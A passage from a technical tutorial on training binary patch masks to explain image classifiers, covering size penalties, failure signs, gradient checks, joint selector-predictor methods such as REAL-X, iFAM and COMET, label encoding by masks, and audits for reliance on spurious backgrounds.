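λ is still large when the share reaches the target, so it keeps closing gates that should stay open. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore reset λ to zero whenever the target is met. Resetting suits long training, but in the 300-step run above, λ would need 100 steps to climb back to 0.05, so lowering it gradually is safer.

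Other methods add a penalty for missing the target. *SPOT* (2025), which removes tokens from vision transformers to save computation, penalises the gap between the actual and target share of tokens. *AIM* compares the active share of its masks with a threshold and gives this term a weight of 6, which makes it about as large as the classification loss. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) train game-playing agents with the penalty (share − target)², where the share is the fraction of open paths through the attention layers. They set the target to 5% and found that a wide range of targets worked.

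With a squared penalty, the share usually settles slightly off target, because the penalty's slope is zero at the target. For the 196 additive patches, which together lower the loss by 4, a penalty of κ(share − target)² leaves the share 2/κ above the target. That is 2 percentage points for κ = 100 and 20 percentage points for κ = 10.

The target should apply to the whole mask, not to each patch. Bengio and colleagues wanted each gate to be open for 10% of images, and penalised any gate whose average value over a batch differed from 0.1. A gate can meet this target by opening fully for one image in ten, or by outputting 0.1 for every image. They noticed that gates tended towards the second, which they called "indecisiveness". Adding noise before the sigmoid helped, but was unnecessary for gates trained with the straight-through or score-function estimator.

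The test threshold also needed tuning. A threshold of 0.5 opened the wrong proportion of gates, so they searched for the one that opened 10%. If every keep probability in a patch mask were 0.1, each random draw would show about 20 patches, but a threshold of 0.5 would show none.

### Signs of failure

| Failure | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| All patches kept | The average keep probability stays near 1 and the loss matches that of the full image | Raise λ or set a target share |
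| All patches hidden | The loss matches that of the blank image | Lower λ, or start with more of the image visible |
| Probabilities stuck in the middle | More than 39 of the 196 lie between 0.15 and 0.85 | Raise the learning rate and remove weight decay from the logits |
| Patches that never return | A probability falls below 0.01 early and stays there | Keep the logits between −4 and 4 |
| Masks that change with the seed | The masks share few patches | Compare their losses |
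| Thresholding changes the decision | The final mask has a much higher loss than the drawn masks | Try other thresholds and flip single patches |

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* notes that a classifier will use as much of the image as it can, so a mask naturally keeps everything when nothing penalises its size. This failure can be hard to see with soft masks, because the mask can satisfy a penalty on its average value by dimming the whole image evenly, without selecting anything. A histogram of the mask values would then show a single peak away from 0 and 1.

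Vision DiffMask collapsed to hiding the whole image when its untrained gates hid much more than 30% of it, which was too much for the method to learn a useful filler. When the gates started too far open, they never hid anything. FIDO could start with half the image hidden, perhaps because its filler was ready-made and it fitted each mask to only one image.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues traced a case of stuck probabilities to the learning rate. An earlier team had run hundreds of experiments with gates in a ResNet50, and the networks either kept all their gates or did little better than guessing. In the related network that Gallego-Posada and colleagues studied, the gates hardly moved from their starting values at a learning rate of 0.1. Raising the rate to 6 separated them into open and closed without hurting accuracy. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, can also keep the probabilities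 in a patch mask from separating. If it acts on the logits, it pulls them towards zero and the keep probabilities towards 0.5.

A patch may stay out because it is useless, so a low keep probability alone doesn't prove that training has failed. A low probability becomes a problem when training no longer tests the patch. At a keep probability of 0.001, a patch appears in only two or three of the run's 2,400 draws. Limiting the logits to the range from −4 to 4 keeps the probability at about 0.018 or higher, which gives each patch at least about 43 expected appearances. Bengio and colleagues proposed raising a unit's bias whenever its average activity falls too low, a similar safeguard against units that switch off permanently.

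Two random masks of 39 patches would share about eight by chance, so an overlap of eight between seeds is no better than chance. If one mask has a clearly higher loss plus penalty, that run failed. If the totals are about equal, the training may have worked both times and found two sufficient sets, and then the audit should report both. Chang and colleagues got similar masks from four seeds on the examples they show.

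A decision can change after thresholding because none of the masks sampled during training resembled the final one. If a predictor trains along with the mask, its internal averages can also be wrong for the final mask. Jia and Rinard saw this in ProbMask, a method that trains networks with random masks on their weights. The networks' accuracy dropped sharply unless they were trained further with the mask fixed. Recomputing the averages on each test batch recovered 13 to 18 percentage points.

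A useful check on the final mask is to flip each patch one at a time, which takes 197 forward passes, including one for the unflipped mask. If any single flip lowers the loss plus penalty, the mask isn't even a local minimum.

### The flip check

All these signs describe the mask. The flip check compares the gradient estimate that produced it with the true gradient, p(1 − p) times the average difference in loss between keeping and hiding the patch. Choose ten patches, including some that the mask keeps, some that it hides and some that are undecided. Then draw 100 masks from the current keep probabilities and flip each chosen patch while the others stay as drawn:

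```
diff = zeros(N)
for k in range(100):
    m = draw_mask(p)
    base = loss(m)                      # 1 forward pass
    for i in chosen:                    # 10 forward passes
        other = loss(flip(m, i))
        diff[i] += base - other if m[i] == 1 else other - base
true_gradient = p * (1 - p) * diff / 100
```

The drawn mask already gives one of the two losses for every patch, so each draw takes 11 forward passes and the whole check takes 1,100. Checking all 196 patches would take 19,700 forward passes. The straight-through estimator or ReinMax needs another 100 backward passes on the same masks. Both sides of the comparison should omit the size penalty, since its gradient is known exactly.

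The check has to average over draws because a patch's effect depends on which other patches are visible. In the earlier example of an object patch and a background patch, keeping the object lowers the loss by 0.022 if the background is visible and by 0.588 if it is hidden. When the background's keep probability is 0.9, the average reduction is 0.079, which is above λ = 0.05, so the object is worth keeping. With ten draws, there is a 35% chance that the background is never hidden. The measured average would then be 0.022, and the object would appear not worth keeping. With 100 draws, the standard error of the average is 0.017.

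The first check is whether each estimate has the same sign as the true gradient. If an estimate has the wrong sign by more than its standard error, training is moving that patch in the wrong direction. The second check is the ratio of each estimate to the true gradient. If the ratio is about the same for all ten patches, the ranking is probably sound but λ has the wrong strength. In the one-patch example at p = 0.9, the straight-through estimate is 23% of the true gradient, so a λ of 1 acts like a λ of 4.4. If the ratios differ widely, the estimator gives some patches too much weight relative to others, and changing λ will not correct that. For the identity version of straight-through, the correct reference is the plain average difference, without p(1 − p).

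If an estimator is unbiased, the check can only reveal programming errors, and noise makes these hard to find. For the 196 additive patches at p = 0.5, reducing DisARM's noise to a tenth of the gradient would take about 19,600 pairs of masks, so a smaller grid is more practical.

### Trying every mask on a 4 by 4 grid

A classifier that processes 500 images a second can run all 65,536 masks of a 4 by 4 grid in a little over two minutes, and the losses can be stored in a table. A transformer's 14 by 14 grid of tokens does not divide evenly by four, so the squares should alternate between four and three tokens in both width and height. Each square covers about 12 tokens, so λ should be about 12 times as large as on the full grid.

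The table gives the best mask for any λ without running the classifier again. You can then train on the same grid with several seeds and count how many of the 65,536 masks have a lower loss plus penalty than the mask each run found. The table also shows whether two quite different masks are almost equally good, which would explain disagreement between seeds.

The exact gradient at any keep probabilities is a weighted sum over the table of losses. DisARM can also look up its losses there, so it takes almost no time to evaluate the about 1,500 pairs needed to reduce its noise to a tenth of the gradient (for 16 additive patches). Straight-through and ReinMax still need backward passes because the table doesn't contain slopes.

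The straight-through estimator is usually more biased on the small grid than on the full one, because each large square has more influence on the decision. It is also less noisy, because only 15 other squares add noise instead of 195. An estimator that fails on the small grid because of bias may therefore still work on the full grid, and one that works on the small grid may be too noisy for 196 patches, so the full-size run needs its own check with several seeds.

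## Training the mask and the classifier together

In joint training, the classifier learns at the same time as the mask. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the selector and the predictor together to reduce

E[−ln q(label | masked image) + λ × (number of patches kept)],

where q is the predictor's probability and the average covers the training images and the drawn masks. Only the selector's weights need one of the gradient estimators from the earlier sections.

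Training the predictor alongside the selector avoids much of the missingness bias, since the predictor sees masked images during training and adapts to the filler. But the predictor can also learn to respond to anything that differs between the classes, including the mask itself. A frozen classifier guards against this because keeping a patch helps only if the classifier already responds to what it receives.

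### L2X and INVASE

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, a method for explaining a classifier whose weights are fixed. The user sets a number k, and the selector makes k random draws with the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, each favouring one input feature. The mask gives each feature the largest value it received in any draw. Two draws can favour the same feature, so L2X selects at most k features. It sets the hidden features to zero and trains the predictor to reproduce the fixed classifier's output from the rest. The paper applied L2X to film reviews, among other data, to mark the key words.

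In this scheme, the fixed classifier never processes a masked input. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X implicitly trains a second model, called a surrogate, to match the fixed classifier's predictions, so the mask is direct evidence only about the surrogate. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) restates L2X as maximum-likelihood training on labels drawn from the fixed classifier's predictions. The same procedure trains a new classifier with a built-in mask if it uses the dataset's own labels instead.

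INVASE, published in 2019, does not fix the number of features to keep. It samples whether to keep or hide each feature separately, adds a penalty for each one kept, and trains the selector with the score-function estimator. Its baseline is the loss of a third network that receives the complete input.

### How the choice of patches can reveal the label

Suppose a selector can tell waterbirds from landbirds with 99% accuracy from the full photograph. It keeps only the top-left patch for a waterbird and only the top-right patch for a landbird, and both patches show sky. The predictor learns to classify the bird by which corner is visible. In this failure, called encoding, the predictor is right 99% of the time although the sky contains no information about the bird.

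The size penalty further favors encoding. With λ = 0.05, a mask that shows ten patches of the bird and gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 has a total loss of 0.051 + 0.5 = 0.551. The corner code has a loss of 0.056 + 0.05 = 0.106. If a blank image stood for "landbird", the average loss would fall to 0.081. Encoding is also possible with many classes. On a 14 by 14 grid, one visible patch has 196 possible positions and two have 19,110, more than enough for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

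*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this in general. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution to the joint objective keeps at most one feature. The argument extends to uncertain labels, because each mask can stand for a different list of class probabilities.

The code can emerge in training without anyone designing it. If the selected positions happen to differ slightly between classes early in training, the predictor learns to use the difference, and the selector's gradient then strengthens it. In an audit, this could completely hide the reliance on spurious features. For example, the selector might recognise waterbirds by the water but produce a mask that shows a patch of sky.

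In a milder form of the problem, the mask shows real evidence but omits the feature that determined which evidence was relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, where a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the patient's risk. A jointly trained selector can use the blood test to pick the right image and then hide the test, because the choice of image already reveals its result. In the three synthetic datasets Jethani and colleagues used, the sign of one variable determined which of the others produced the label. Jointly trained selectors kept that variable in only 24% to 62% of cases.

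### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues propose a test, EVAL-X, that trains a separate evaluator network on randomly masked inputs, in which each feature stays visible with probability 0.5. Because these masks are independent of the image, the evaluator can learn only from the visible contents. The test then runs the evaluator on inputs masked by the selector. With the corner code, accuracy would fall from 99% to about 50%.

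Retraining an evaluator on the selector's own masks would defeat the purpose, because the evaluator would learn the selector's code. *Don't be fooled* (2023) raises the same objection to evaluations that retrain a model for each explanation method.

REAL-X applies the idea during training. Each step has two parts:

1. Hide a random half of the features, on average, and update the predictor on the result.
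2. Draw a mask from the selector and update the selector, using REBAR, to lower the predictor's loss plus the size penalty. Leave the predictor unchanged.

The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it can't learn a code from them. Jethani and colleagues found that training the predictor first and the selector second worked about as well as training them together. REAL-X is therefore close to fitting a selector to a frozen classifier that has already learned to handle partial images.

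They compared the methods on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the 97.8% accuracy of a classifier given all the pixels. BASE-X is a control that trains the mask and classifier together but uses the same penalty and gradient estimator as REAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
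|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96% accuracy from a single visible pixel, but when measured with EVAL-X, its accuracy was little better than guessing among ten digits. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X shows the effect of training the predictor separately, since little else differs. INVASE is less clear because it selected much the same pixels for every digit, which suggests poor optimisation more than a selector that encodes the label in its choice of pixels.

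The second test used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Under EVAL-X, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X, both close to chance. REAL-X did better and tended to mark the margins of the heart, which doctors use for this diagnosis. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' masks on 50 X-rays by whether the visible part was enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57).

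Training on random masks prepares the predictor poorly for a small final mask. On a 14 by 14 grid, a keep probability of 0.5 leaves 98 patches visible on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A mask that keeps 39 patches is more than eight standard deviations below that average, so it would almost never appear in training. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024) make the related criticism in *Comprehensive Attribution* that a predictor trained on random masks performs below its best on selected ones. EVAL-X's evaluator has the same problem, so a low score could partly reflect unfamiliar masks. Drawing a new keep probability for each training image, from nearly 0 to 1, would cover masks of every size while keeping them independent of the label.

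### Selecting the evidence that happens to agree

EVAL-X detects a code made of uninformative patches, but a selector can also leak the label through its choice between informative patches. Suppose the bird covers ten patches and determines the label. Two background patches, A and B, each point to the correct label in 80% of images, independently of each other. A selector that always keeps A gives 80% accuracy. Another selector works out the label from the bird, keeps A if A points to that label, and otherwise keeps B. The visible patch then points to the correct label in 80% + 20% × 80% = 96% of images. EVAL-X would score this selector's masks at 96%, although the selector relied on the bird and the masks show only background.

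*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers both this case and the corner code. A mask is encoding if, given the contents of the visible patches, the label still depends on which patches the selector chose. In the corner code, the sky alone gives 50% certainty about the label, and knowing which corner the selector chose raises it to 99%. In the second example, patch A alone gives 80% certainty, and knowing that the selector kept A raises it to 100%.

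By this definition, a non-encoding mask contains all the informative inputs that the selector used to produce it. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". An audit for spurious regions needs it, because if the selector uses the water to choose the mask, the mask will include the water.

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X and two other scores, ROAR and FRESH, do not rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already shown that EVAL-X is easy to mislead. It took the label a model had predicted for a film review and selected words by their statistical association with that label, using nothing else from the model. EVAL-X did not flag these explanations at any length from 10 to 100 words or word pieces. Puli and colleagues' stricter score, STRIPE-X, does rank non-encoding explanations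 higher. They used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models had generated for the sentiment of film reviews.

REAL-X can have the same problem, since its predictor trains the same way as EVAL-X's evaluator. In the example with A and B, always keeping A gives an average loss of 0.50, while keeping the patch that agrees gives 0.28. At λ = 0.05, the ten patches of the bird would add 0.5 in penalties alone, so training favours the misleading mask.

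The definition suggests a practical check, which is to train one evaluator on random masks of the same size as the selector's and another on the selector's own masks, then compare their losses on new images masked by the selector. If the second evaluator's loss is clearly lower, the choice of patches probably carries information beyond their contents. In the example, the losses are 0.28 and 0.10. The difference would not show up in accuracy, because both evaluators are right 96% of the time.

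### iFAM: limiting what the selector can do

REAL-X restricts how the predictor trains. Aniraj and colleagues instead restrict the selector. Their two-stage model, iFAM (Inherently Faithful Attention Maps), builds its mask from object parts that recur across the dataset:

1. The first stage processes the whole image with a vision transformer. It assigns each patch to one of K foreground parts or to the background, using a learned vector, called a prototype, for each part. Gumbel-Softmax pushes each patch's weights towards a single part.
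2. A discretisation step makes these assignments exact and merges the K parts into one binary mask. Background patches get a 0.
3. The second stage is another transformer, with attention limited to the kept tokens in every layer. It classifies the image from those tokens alone.
4. In the backward pass, the straight-through estimator replaces the hard mask with the soft part weights, so the second stage's loss can also train the first.

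The method needs only class labels, not object outlines. The first stage has its own classification loss, plus losses that shape the parts using general assumptions about objects. One of these pushes the prototypes to differ from each other, and another favours background near the edges of the picture. All classes share the same parts, which makes an arbitrary code for each class harder to form, but still possible. The experiments measure robustness to misleading backgrounds and do not test directly for such a code.

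On Waterbirds, iFAM reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.0%, close to the 97.2% of a model whose early masks came from human-drawn outlines. On MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog pictures, iFAM reached 88.6%. Dogs appear mostly outdoors in the MetaShift training pictures, but every test picture has an indoor background.

ImageNet-9 measures dependence on the background more directly. Its images show objects from nine broad classes, each pasted onto a background from either the same class or a random one. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. iFAM scored 93.5% with same-class backgrounds and 91.1% with random ones, and its gap of 2.4 points was the smallest of all the models compared.

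The gain was also large on chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, where drainage tubes are a misleading cue because doctors insert them after the diagnosis. The area under the curve for the worst group (50% for random guessing) was 48.1% for a single-stage model with late masking, 65.9% for iFAM, and 72.0% for a model with human-drawn boxes.

#### What the pretrained backbone contributes

Both stages start from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned general image features without labels. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on Waterbirds without a mask gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 63.7% for a conventionally trained ResNet50. The mask added only 1.2 points to the DINOv2 result. On MetaShift, DINOv2 without a mask reached 76.8% and the mask added almost 12 points, so MetaShift is much stronger evidence for the design.

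Better pretraining does not always reduce reliance on the background. On ImageNet-9, DINOv2 had a gap of 6.0 points, which is larger than the gaps of standard networks trained only on ImageNet. On the 200 bird species described earlier, fine-tuning DINOv2 raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.2% to 91.6%, but lowered accuracy on photographs with replaced backgrounds from 76.6% to 68.4%. iFAM with four parts reached 86.1% on photographs with replaced backgrounds.

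#### Removing one component at a time

Aniraj and colleagues also trained versions of the four-part model with one component changed.

| Version | MetaShift, worst group | 200 bird species, replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Soft masks | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Second stage frozen | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| No classification loss in the first stage | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 79.1% | 80.2% |
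| No second stage | 75.5% | 76.0% |

Removing the second stage hurts performance the most, with a 13-point loss on MetaShift. This leaves one network instead of two, with late masking and soft masks, so the loss does not measure the effect of early masking alone. The earlier comparison with given masks, which kept the masks the same, supports the same conclusion.

Without the part-shaping losses, iFAM becomes an ordinary jointly trained selector and predictor, and it drops 9.5 points on MetaShift. A classification loss rewards any region that predicts the label, including the sofa behind a cat. The part-shaping losses add a preference for objects, which the labels can't provide. But the version without these losses also has one part instead of four, so the number of parts may explain some of the drop.

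Soft masks did little harm, probably because the part weights were already close to 0 or 1. They raised accuracy on ordinary bird photographs from 90.1% to 90.6%, as one would expect if they let through a little useful background. The other two versions show that the selector benefits from its own classification loss and that the predictor has to adapt to masked images.

Using eight parts instead of four lowered worst-group accuracy on MetaShift to 78.8%, and one of the eight parts covered indoor surroundings. The next section describes how a user can find and remove such a part.

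If 30% of the patches remain, Aniraj and colleagues estimate that the two networks together use about 22.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.5 billion for one standard transformer. That is less than two standard transformers would use, but the saving applies only after training.

### COMET: the whole object instead of a sufficient part

A selector that only has to preserve the prediction may stop at a duck's beak. In medical images, this could leave out a second tumour. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a completeness requirement to sufficiency, under which the hidden part must reveal nothing about the label. Their method, COMET, adds a third network, the detector, which trains on full images and then tries to classify the hidden part. The selector minimises

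(predictor's loss on the kept part) − a × (detector's loss on the hidden part) + b × (excess mask area),

where a and b are weights and the excess is the share of the image kept above a chosen limit. The masks are soft, and the filler is the average pixel value of the dataset. This is a joint version of the hybrid of preservation and deletion described earlier.

The detector is also meant to prevent interlocking, in which a selector starts with poor regions, the predictor learns to use them, and each then keeps the other from changing. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a ResNet18 on ImageNet-9. The loss was 0.0027 when the selector showed the foreground to a predictor trained on foregrounds, 0.0080 when both used the background, and 0.0298 and 0.0320 for the two mismatched combinations. Once both networks use the background, changing either one alone makes the loss about four times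 as large, even though changing both would reduce it. The detector does not train on the selector's choices, so it can still recognise an object that the selector has hidden.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the background is pure noise, but their reported loss of 0.0080 makes this doubtful. Guessing among nine equally common classes would give a loss of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so either the backgrounds predicted the labels or the network had memorised them.

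If the background is predictive, completeness favors keeping it in the mask. In the earlier example of one object patch and one background patch, with the same fixed classifier as predictor and detector, a = 1 and no excess area, the objective is 0.032 when the mask keeps only the object, −0.032 when it keeps only the background, and −0.642 when it keeps both. COMET minimizes this objective, so it would keep the spurious patch along with the object. This helps find all the evidence a classifier could use, but it does not protect the predictor from misleading backgrounds.

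Zhang and colleagues prove that the best selector is both sufficient and complete, but the proof requires the detector to classify partial images correctly. The detector trains only on whole images, so missingness bias can affect it. The selector can also raise the detector's loss by making the hidden part resemble a different class, a weakness that Chang and colleagues also saw in deletion masks. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than an ordinary classifier, and masks that cover more of the object.

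### AIM: masks on the features of a convolutional network

*AIM* masks the feature maps at several depths of a convolutional network, rather than the input. At each depth, a small network uses the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation to output a binary mask. AIM starts with the deepest features and combines their masked version with the masked features of earlier layers, so information about the whole object helps select finer detail. Each depth has its own classification loss. On datasets with misleading backgrounds, the target visible share starts at 100% and gradually falls to 25% or 35% during training.

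When the masks instead acted on each layer's output as it passed up through the network, accuracy on 200 bird species was 72.8%, compared with 88.8% for AIM at the same depth and target. The masks also tended to stay fully open, despite the penalty on their area.

The table compares the methods that have results with and without masks on the same type of network. The Waterbirds and MetaShift figures are worst-group accuracies. The AIM figures are the best of four settings, whose accuracies ranged from 90.7% to 92.7% on the standard Waterbirds and from 73.6% to 78.1% on the harsher version. The last row is for noise masks, which the next subsection covers.

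| Method and test | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| iFAM, Waterbirds | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| iFAM, MetaShift | 76.8% | 88.6% |
| AIM, Waterbirds | 81.6% | 92.7% |
| AIM, Waterbirds with no exceptions in training | 39.6% | 78.1% |
| Noise masks, ImageNet with swapped backgrounds | 57.2% | 60.0% |

AIM improves results on the harsher Waterbirds even though the training set has no exceptions, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. *AIM* conjectures that a model forced to select some regions will keep those that generalise best, but the training loss cannot identify those regions in this dataset. The preference for birds probably comes at least partly from the network's pretraining on ImageNet, whose labels mostly name objects.

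Localisation also did not always improve with accuracy. *AIM* measures the share of a heatmap's weight that falls on the bird. For one setting on the standard Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.7% while this share fell from 68% to 63%. On the harsher version, the same setting raised accuracy from 39.6% to 77.1% with no change in the share. Because AIM masks features instead of the input, an unmasked position on the bird may still carry information about the water.

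### Noise masks and a classifier that handles both versions

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* masks the input itself. A selector produces a nearly binary mask over the pixels, and the method fills the hidden region with random noise that has the same average and spread as the image. A single ResNet-18 classifies both the masked and the original image. The training loss is an equally weighted sum of five terms: a classification loss for each version, a sparsity loss, a smoothness loss, and a consistency loss that keeps the network's features for the two versions similar.

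An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 70.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while the jointly trained one reached 69.8% on original images and 68.0% on masked ones. The drop with masking was larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy was 67.0% compared with 75.5% for the ordinary network. The sparsity loss pulls the mask values towards a distribution with an average of 0.29, but the ImageNet masks averaged about 0.5, so the modest loss of accuracy there applies to masks that keep roughly half the image.

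On images with swapped backgrounds, the jointly trained network scored 60.0% with its mask and 57.3% without it, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary network. Joint training did not make the classifier itself less dependent on the background. The small gain came from hiding part of the background at test time.

If the two predictions disagree, something outside the mask probably affected the prediction for the original image. Agreement is weaker evidence that the hidden region is irrelevant, since that region could contain a second sufficient set. Training on original images also doesn't rule out encoding, because the classifier can still learn to treat the noise pattern of a masked image as a signal.

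A mask can also satisfy the sparsity loss without selecting anything useful. Ultrasound scans have wide black margins, and hiding them was enough to meet the target, so the masks often kept the whole central part of the scan.

### Does the selector work on new images?

A predictor that receives only the bird is protected from a new background, but the selector still has to find the bird against that background. It processes the full image and may depend on cues that are missing from new pictures.

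Horsch and colleagues studied this problem with game-playing agents on Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels of a game and then played 100 new ones. One agent had an ordinary selector, a convolutional network that took the whole screen as input and faded individual pixels. Another had hard masks on the attention between tokens, with the target of 5% open paths mentioned earlier. A third used attention without masks.

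The table gives the average scores on new levels for three of the ten games, over ten random seeds.

| Game | Attention without masks | Input masks | Sparse attention masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 3.9 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Chaser | 2.7 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Maze | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Input masks improved the average score in only four of the ten games, while sparse attention masks improved it in all ten. Horsch and colleagues attribute the difference to how the masks are computed. An input mask's value at one pixel can depend on the whole screen, including details peculiar to a training level. In the first attention layer, each mask value depends only on the two tokens it connects. Later layers receive tokens that combine only a few inputs, so their masks also depend on less of the screen.

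In dodgeball, the agent mainly needs to know what is nearby. On one new level, the agent with sparse attention attended to the area it was facing, as it had in training. The agent with input masks attended partly to its surroundings and partly to regions with no apparent use. Masks helped less in mazes, perhaps because mazes require information from most of the screen.

Better generalisation only partly explains these scores. In dodgeball, sparse attention also scored higher on the training levels, with 13.2 against 5.3 for attention without masks. It kept 83% of its training score on new levels, compared with 72% without masks and 71% with input masks. The two kinds of mask also differ in several ways, since the input mask is soft and acts on pixels, while the attention mask is hard and has a sparsity target. Horsch and colleagues did not test on photographs, so it is unknown whether a patch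 selector built this way would find birds on new backgrounds more reliably.

iFAM offers some direct evidence for photographs. Aniraj and colleagues trained it on ordinary pictures of 200 bird species and compared its masks with human-drawn outlines after replacing the backgrounds. The area shared by the mask and the outline was 64% of the total area covered by either when the model used four parts, and 70% when it used sixteen. Objects in the new backgrounds often ended up in the mask. Yet classification accuracy was almost identical, at 86.1% and 86.2%. Early masks from a segmentation network trained on outlines gave 88.8%, so selector errors probably reduced accuracy by at most a few points. The masks were much less precise than the accuracy suggests, and anyone using them as evidence should check them separately on new backgrounds.

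## Using masks to detect reliance on spurious regions

A mask that keeps the water and hides the bird in one photograph is only a reason to investigate whether the classifier relies on water. To conclude that it does, an auditor has to find the same pattern in many images, then show that changing the water changes the decision.

### The procedure

1. Learn a mask for each of several hundred images, fitted to the class that the classifier predicted. Include training images and images that the classifier got wrong. At FIDO's speed of about a minute per image, 500 images take a little over eight hours. A classifier with a built-in selector outputs its masks directly.
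2. Outline the object in each image and compute the share of kept patches that lie outside the outline.
3. Group the results by class, and within each class by whether the classifier was right.
4. Look through the images with the largest shares and note which regions recur, such as water, a person or a caption in one corner.
5. Change the suspected region in images that played no part in finding it, and count how often the decision changes.

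The share of kept patches that fall outside the object (step 2) needs to be compared with the share for a random mask. Suppose a bird covers 49 of 196 patches, and the mask keeps 20 patches, 14 of them outside the bird's outline. That share is 70%, but a random mask would have 75% of its patches outside on average, so a failed training run could produce the same number. Step 2 also needs a rule for whether patches on the bird's edge count as part of the bird. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) counts a patch as part of the object if the object fills at least 25% of it.

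Step 5 needs a control, because cutting out a bird and pasting it elsewhere can change the prediction regardless of the new background. One option is to paste each bird onto both a land scene and a different water scene. If 58 of 200 waterbirds change class on land and 6 change on the new water, the kind of background accounts for a difference of 52 images, or 26 percentage points. For a small cue such as a caption, adding the cue to images of other classes and counting how many change class is easier.

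### Why the last step is needed

Two classifiers can have identical masks and still behave differently when the background changes. Suppose each applies a sigmoid to a score to get the probability of "waterbird". Both add 2 to the score for a visible waterbird and 3 for visible water. Classifier A also subtracts 3 for visible land, while classifier B ignores land. The filler for hidden patches doesn't change either score.

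| What the classifier receives | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird and water | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Water only | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Waterbird only | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.269 | 0.881 |

If the bird and the water take up one patch each and λ = 0.05, the best mask for both classifiers keeps only the water. Its loss plus penalty is 0.099, compared with 0.107 for both patches and 0.177 for the bird alone. A deletion mask can't distinguish the classifiers either, because they give the same probability for every masked version of the photograph. Yet only classifier A mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. Masking doesn't reveal this difference because hiding a region only removes evidence, whereas replacing it can add evidence for another class.

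### Searching for sufficient pixels

Much of the evidence about misleading regions comes from searches and deletions, not from learned masks. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with the whole image and repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least, replacing it with the dataset's average colour. On CIFAR-10, they kept the last 5% of pixels to remain visible, about 51 of the 1,024 in each image.

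The table gives test accuracy in percent for three types of convolutional network.

| Training and test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Trained on full images, tested on the selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Trained on full images, tested on a random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Trained and tested on the selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
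| Trained and tested on a random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

On average, the original networks were one to four percentage points more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced images got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, since new networks can learn from them. The retraining results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the search chose pixels to support a particular class, so their positions could encode the label. The pixels selected for one ResNet18 also transferred poorly to other networks trained on full images. The first network classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with a different random start reached only 25.8%. It is safer to conclude that each network can be confident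 on a few pixels that mean nothing to a person.

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that ranks pixels by gradients and hides many at once. On average, an Inception v3 network could reach 90% confidence from about 9% of an image. The pixels sufficient for this confidence were mostly on the plate's edge and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light. In a sample of 1,000 images, the sufficient pixels clustered along the image borders.

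Some of that clustering may come from the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster search favoured the edges more than the original one did, and a cluster at the bottom of ResNet20's images came from how the original search broke ties. The pixels are sufficient either way, but step 4 is worth repeating with a second method before testing a region that recurs across images.

The search results are also a reason to separate correct and incorrect decisions in step 3. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and would be expected to need more pixels to reach the same threshold.

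### Discarding one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, don't learn a mask either. They remove each of a vision transformer's 196 patch tokens in turn and record the influence of token k,

Δₖ = (probability of the correct class with all tokens) − (probability without token k).

They then compare the tokens inside a box around the object with those outside it, using two ratios:

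A-TSI = (average Δ outside the box) / (average Δ inside the box)

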